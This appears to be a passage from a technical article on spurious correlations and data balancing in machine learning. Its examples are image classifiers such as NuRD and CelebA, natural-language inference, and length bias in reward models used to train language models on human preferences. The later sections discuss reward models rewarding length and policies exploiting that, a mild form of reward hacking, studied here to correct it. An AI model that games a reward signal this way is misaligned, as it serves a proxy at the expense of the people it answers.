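where $z_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ in example $i$ and the bars denote weighted averages. Ten features then require ten equations instead of 2,048 filled cells. Schrouff and colleagues recommend a method by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues that controls for all the recorded factors. Another family of methods, often called stable learning, seeks weights that make a network's internal features uncorrelated with one another, so nobody has to list the spurious ones. But this may also break up features that belong together, such as an animal's ears and its tail.

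Several features can jointly predict the label even when each one is uncorrelated with it. Suppose three binary features all match the label in a quarter of the weighted data, and exactly one matches in the rest, each equally often. Each feature then matches half of the time and is useless alone. But the majority of the three is wrong in 75% of cases, so a network could predict the label with 75% accuracy by choosing the opposite of the majority.

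Editing images avoids the shortage by creating the missing combinations. On UrbanCars, Alavi's method reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% when it could choose from exact edits, such as swapping the background, compared with 86.9% for the best method that used group labels. With edits made by an image generator, it reached 72.0%. On the bird photographs with only the background randomised, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits were bad, replacing the bird with one of the other class but keeping the old label.

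### Features that mix the label with something else

Some features also don't separate neatly into true and spurious parts. Schrouff and colleagues changed their MNIST task so that the noise is blue if the label or $Z$ is 1, and red if both are 0. They kept $Z$ independent of the label, so the data were already balanced.

Let the label $Y$ and a second variable $Z$ be independent fair coin tosses. An image is red if both are 0 and blue otherwise, so two thirds of blue images have label 1. All blue images with $Z=0$ have label 1, but only half of those with $Z=1$ do. The label and $Z$ are therefore dependent given the colour, although they are independent overall. A classifier that uses only colour would give label 1 an average probability of 1/3 when $Z=0$ and 2/3 when $Z=1$, even though label 1 is equally common in both cases.

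Every red image in these data had label 0, so the label of a red image could be predicted perfectly from its colour. In the test data, colour depended on $Z$ alone, so half of the images with label 1 were red. The networks got essentially all of those wrong. Their accuracy was 90.3% on the balanced data and 67.2% on the test data, with a worst-group accuracy of 0.000. Something other than the true feature still helped to predict the label after balancing, which violates one of Schrouff and colleagues' general conditions.

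The remedy comes from Puli and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. Their method, called NuRD, first balances the data and then looks for a representation $r(X)$, a summary of the image, for which $Z$ gives no further information about the label. In the example above, a summary that includes the noise colour fails this requirement, and one that includes only the digit meets it. Among the summaries that qualify, NuRD seeks the one that best predicts the label. It does so by maximising

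$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p(Y \mid r(X))] - \lambda\, I_Q\big((Y, r(X));\,Z\big).$$

The second term is the mutual information between $Z$ and the pair of label and summary, which a second network estimates during training. It is zero only if $Z$ is independent of the pair. This condition is slightly stricter than necessary, because it also requires the summary itself to be independent of $Z$. Puli and colleagues added that requirement because training could otherwise get stuck on summaries that describe only the background.

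A simulation shows how a network can keep the useful part of a mixed feature. The label is 0 or 1, and the inputs are $X_1 = Y - Z + \text{noise}$ and $X_2 = Y + Z + \text{noise}$. $X_2$ has far less noise than $X_1$, so the best predictor on balanced data relies more on $X_2$ and therefore depends on $Z$. Adding the two inputs cancels $Z$ and leaves $2Y$ plus noise. When the relation between $Z$ and the label was reversed at test time, ERM's accuracy fell from 84% to 39%. NuRD reached 58%, close to the 62% achievable from the sum of the inputs, which is limited by the noise in $X_1$.

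NuRD also helps when there are too many spurious features to list individually. $Z$ can be a strip of pixels that contains none of the true signal, such as the border of an X-ray, where several traces of the scanner may appear together. Grouping images by border would put each image in its own group, so NuRD instead trains a classifier to predict the label from the border and uses its output as $P(Y \mid Z)$ in the weight $P(Y)/P(Y \mid Z)$. Each image's weight comes from a classifier that was not trained on that image, which keeps memorised labels out of the weights.

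Puli and colleagues tested this on three image tasks, in each of which the test data reversed the association:

| Task | What served as $Z$ | ERM | NuRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| coloured digits (only 0 and 1) | the most intense pixel | 10% | 75% |
| waterbirds and landbirds | edge of the photograph | 66% | 83% |
| pneumonia, two hospital datasets | edge of the X-ray | 37% | 61% |

The highest possible score on the digits is 75%, and a network trained on birds with unrelated backgrounds scored 90%. The digits do not test the remedy for mixed features because shape and colour are separate there, so balancing alone should be enough. On the X-rays, 61% is far better than ERM but not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Puli and colleagues note that scanners can also differ between departments of one hospital, so the border may not capture everything.

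### Working out what went wrong on CelebA

In practice, one can see that balancing has not worked well enough, but not why, so Schrouff and colleagues looked for signs of the cause. They added a penalty that makes a network's outputs similar for both values of $Z$ among examples with the same label. On the digits with mixed colours, a moderate penalty brought accuracy on the balanced data and the test data close together and clearly improved worst-group accuracy. On the digits with a cross, accuracy on the balanced data levelled off while worst-group accuracy fell to chance. They think these networks had come to rely entirely on the cross.

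They then applied the same reasoning to blond hair and sex in CelebA, testing all the networks on balanced data:

| Training | Accuracy | Worst group | Difference in output between the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| original data | 79.1% | 31.4% | 0.243 |
| balanced data | 83.9% | 67.4% | 0.125 |
| balanced data, pretrained network | 87.4% | 72.6% | 0.111 |
| original data with penalty | 81.3% | 14.6% | 0.001 |

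Balancing helped a great deal but left a 16-point gap between average and worst-group accuracy. One possible cause is that the network's internal features are too poor to separate hair colour from sex. If so, pretraining on ImageNet should help. It raised accuracy but hardly changed the difference between the sexes, so Schrouff and colleagues looked for another cause. The penalty nearly removed that difference, but worst-group accuracy dropped to 14.6%, as with the cross. They concluded that another spurious feature was probably involved.

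The conclusion is tentative. No single recorded attribute stood out as a clue to hair colour in the balanced data, so the researchers suggest that several weak ones may add up or that the important one was never recorded. Worst-group accuracy under the penalty also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points. A simpler possible explanation is that the network rarely predicts "blond". If most of the test images show people without blond hair, such a network could produce all three figures in the last row, and a strong penalty can push a network towards predicting the same label for everyone. Comparing accuracy on blond and non-blond people would show whether this happened.

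### Words that matter without deciding the answer

In text, it is harder to say which features a model should ignore. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to describe a feature. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature did. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with another label would produce the label in question.

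A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so it is irrelevant to whether the review is positive. Removing the word "not" often reverses the meaning of a sentence, but its presence alone doesn't settle whether a review is negative, so it is necessary without being sufficient. In the terms used for images, "not" belongs partly to the true feature, and making a model ignore it would be a mistake.

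Joshi and colleagues tested balancing on MultiNLI, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For their irrelevant feature, they added a pair of exclamation marks to a quarter of the examples, 90% of which were labeled "neutral". Their necessary feature was word overlap, the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first. High overlap often goes with implication, but "the actor paid the doctor" does not imply "the doctor paid the actor", even though both contain the same words.

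For each feature, they made the labels equally common with and without it, then trained a language model on one group and tested it on the other. With the exclamation marks, accuracy was about the same in both groups. But models trained on sentence pairs with high word overlap did badly on pairs with low overlap, even though overlap did not predict the label during training. They did especially badly where the first sentence implied the second.

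The two groups require different knowledge. If the weather was cold for the "whole" week, it was cold for the "entire" week, because the two words are synonyms. Inferring that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place requires knowing geography. A model can't learn geography from examples of synonyms, even if their counts are balanced. The test is harder than ordinary balancing, which would include both groups in training, so it shows that the groups differ but doesn't show that balancing is useless.

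Balancing also affected the two features differently in the models' internal representations. Joshi and colleagues measured how easily a simple classifier could recover each feature from these representations, using a compression score where higher means easier. Balancing cut the score for the exclamation marks from 47.6 to 10.2, while the score for word overlap went from 3.5 to 3.6. Directly removing word overlap from the representation sharply reduced accuracy on the hardest group, while removing the exclamation marks did little harm. The presence of a feature in a network's representation is therefore poor evidence of a problem when the feature is necessary.

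Measuring reliance on a necessary feature is also difficult, because changing the label while keeping the feature means changing something else. One model correctly classified 93.6% of high-overlap pairs without implication from MultiNLI, but 56.2% of those from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so part of the 37-point difference may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than overlap.

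### Balancing length in preference data

The length of an answer raises the same question when developers train language models on human preferences. Annotators see two answers to a prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to give each answer a score $r$, and developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual assumption is that the annotator prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

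$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

If the longer answer usually wins, the reward model can learn to reward length. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted 4,000 answers from a language model and found that scores rose strongly with length. Longer answers may also be better, so the correlation alone does not show that the scores are wrong.

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) tested balancing directly by sorting pairs of answers into bins 10 units wide by difference in length, then making the longer answer win as often as the shorter one in each bin. Balancing discards little data if the association is weak. If the longer answer wins 60% of the pairs in a bin, balancing keeps 80% of them. For the coloured digits, where colour matches the label 90% of the time, it keeps 20%.

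On Stack, which contains answers to technical questions, the language model wrote shorter answers after training with the new reward model, and those answers did better in the evaluation. But on RLCD, a dataset of preferences between model-written answers, length bias remained despite balancing. The researchers suggest that Stack may have other features that are easy to learn. Without such features, a reward model may rely instead on whatever still correlates with length.

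*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures five potentially spurious features of an answer: length in characters, paragraph breaks, the share of words that repeat the question, exclamation marks and bold text. Even recording only which of two answers has more of each gives 32 combinations, or 64 cells with the label. The paper therefore corrects a trained reward model when it is used, without rebuilding the data.

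Another option is to penalize the dependence between reward and length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a conditional and an unconditional version of a causal penalty of this kind. With either version, the resulting answers beat the starting model's answers more often than with an ordinary reward model that had a fixed deduction for length. To check for remaining bias, the researchers sampled 50 answers per prompt, ranked them by reward and compared the average length at each rank.

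### When length reflects quality

Whether balancing is right depends on why longer answers win. Suppose annotators see 1,000 pairs and choose the longer answer in 600. This could happen in at least two ways. Perhaps the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, and annotators pick the better answer 75% of the time whatever its length. Or perhaps length has nothing to do with quality, but annotators like long answers, so they pick the better one 85% of the time when it is longer and 65% when it is shorter. Balancing keeps 400 pairs won by each kind of answer. The better answer then wins this often:

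| Why longer answers win | Better answer is | Before balancing | After balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| they are more often better | longer | 75% | 67% |
| they are more often better | shorter | 75% | 82% |
| annotators like length | longer | 85% | 79% |
| annotators like length | shorter | 65% | 74% |

Balancing reduces the bias from 20 points to about 5 when annotators like length, but it creates a bias against length, where there was none, when longer answers really are better more often. As with noisy labels in graph A, this happens because balancing gives extra weight to pairs that the shorter answer won, and annotators made a mistake in 44% of those pairs. The counts of wins by length are identical in the two cases, so a practitioner cannot use them to determine which case applies.

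*One Bias After Another* (2026) found overcorrection in reward models that had been trained to have no length bias. The paper's own adjustment raised the rewards of long answers by up to 20%, and the rank correlation between length and reward rose from 0.37 to 0.44. The developers of those models may have used methods other than balancing, so the table above shows only one way overcorrection can arise.

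The same ambiguity affects evaluation. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) splits the test pairs by whether annotators chose the longer or the shorter answer, and treats similar accuracy on both sets as a sign of success. A reward model that favours length would do well on the first set and badly on the second. But in the example where longer answers are more often better, a perfect judge of quality would agree with the annotators on 87.5% of the first set and 56% of the second, so a reward model with equal accuracy on both would have to be biased against length.

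Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the right length for a response depends on the task. A summary should be more concise than a story, so no single correction for length suits both. They also point out that complete answers are rarely succinct. If the data contain almost no answers that are both, overlap fails, and a reward model is unlikely to learn how much each quality matters.

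They measured how such correlations affect accuracy using two desirable qualities, truthfulness and instruction-following. Using scores from a public dataset, they defined the reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied how strongly the two were correlated in training. On new pairs with the same correlation as in training, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% with no correlation to 67.6% with a correlation of 0.9. On pairs where the correlation was negative, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63. Breaking up a correlation can therefore help even when neither feature is spurious, as long as the data still show how each one affects the preference.

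Annotators can also be a hidden cause. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated annotators who cared about either helpfulness or harmlessness and wrote different kinds of prompts. When an annotator's aim fully determined the kind of prompt, all three reward models scored below 55% on the opposite pairings of aim and prompt. A model with a separate output for each aim and a penalty on recognising the aim did better once the training data contained some of these pairings.

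Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting data in which researchers deliberately vary one feature at a time. For length, annotators could compare an answer with a padded version that has the same content, and with a shortened version that leaves something out. If annotators prefer the padded version, they are rewarding length itself, and balancing is a reasonable correction. If they reject the shortened version because it lacks information the reader needed, part of the preference for longer answers is a preference for better ones.
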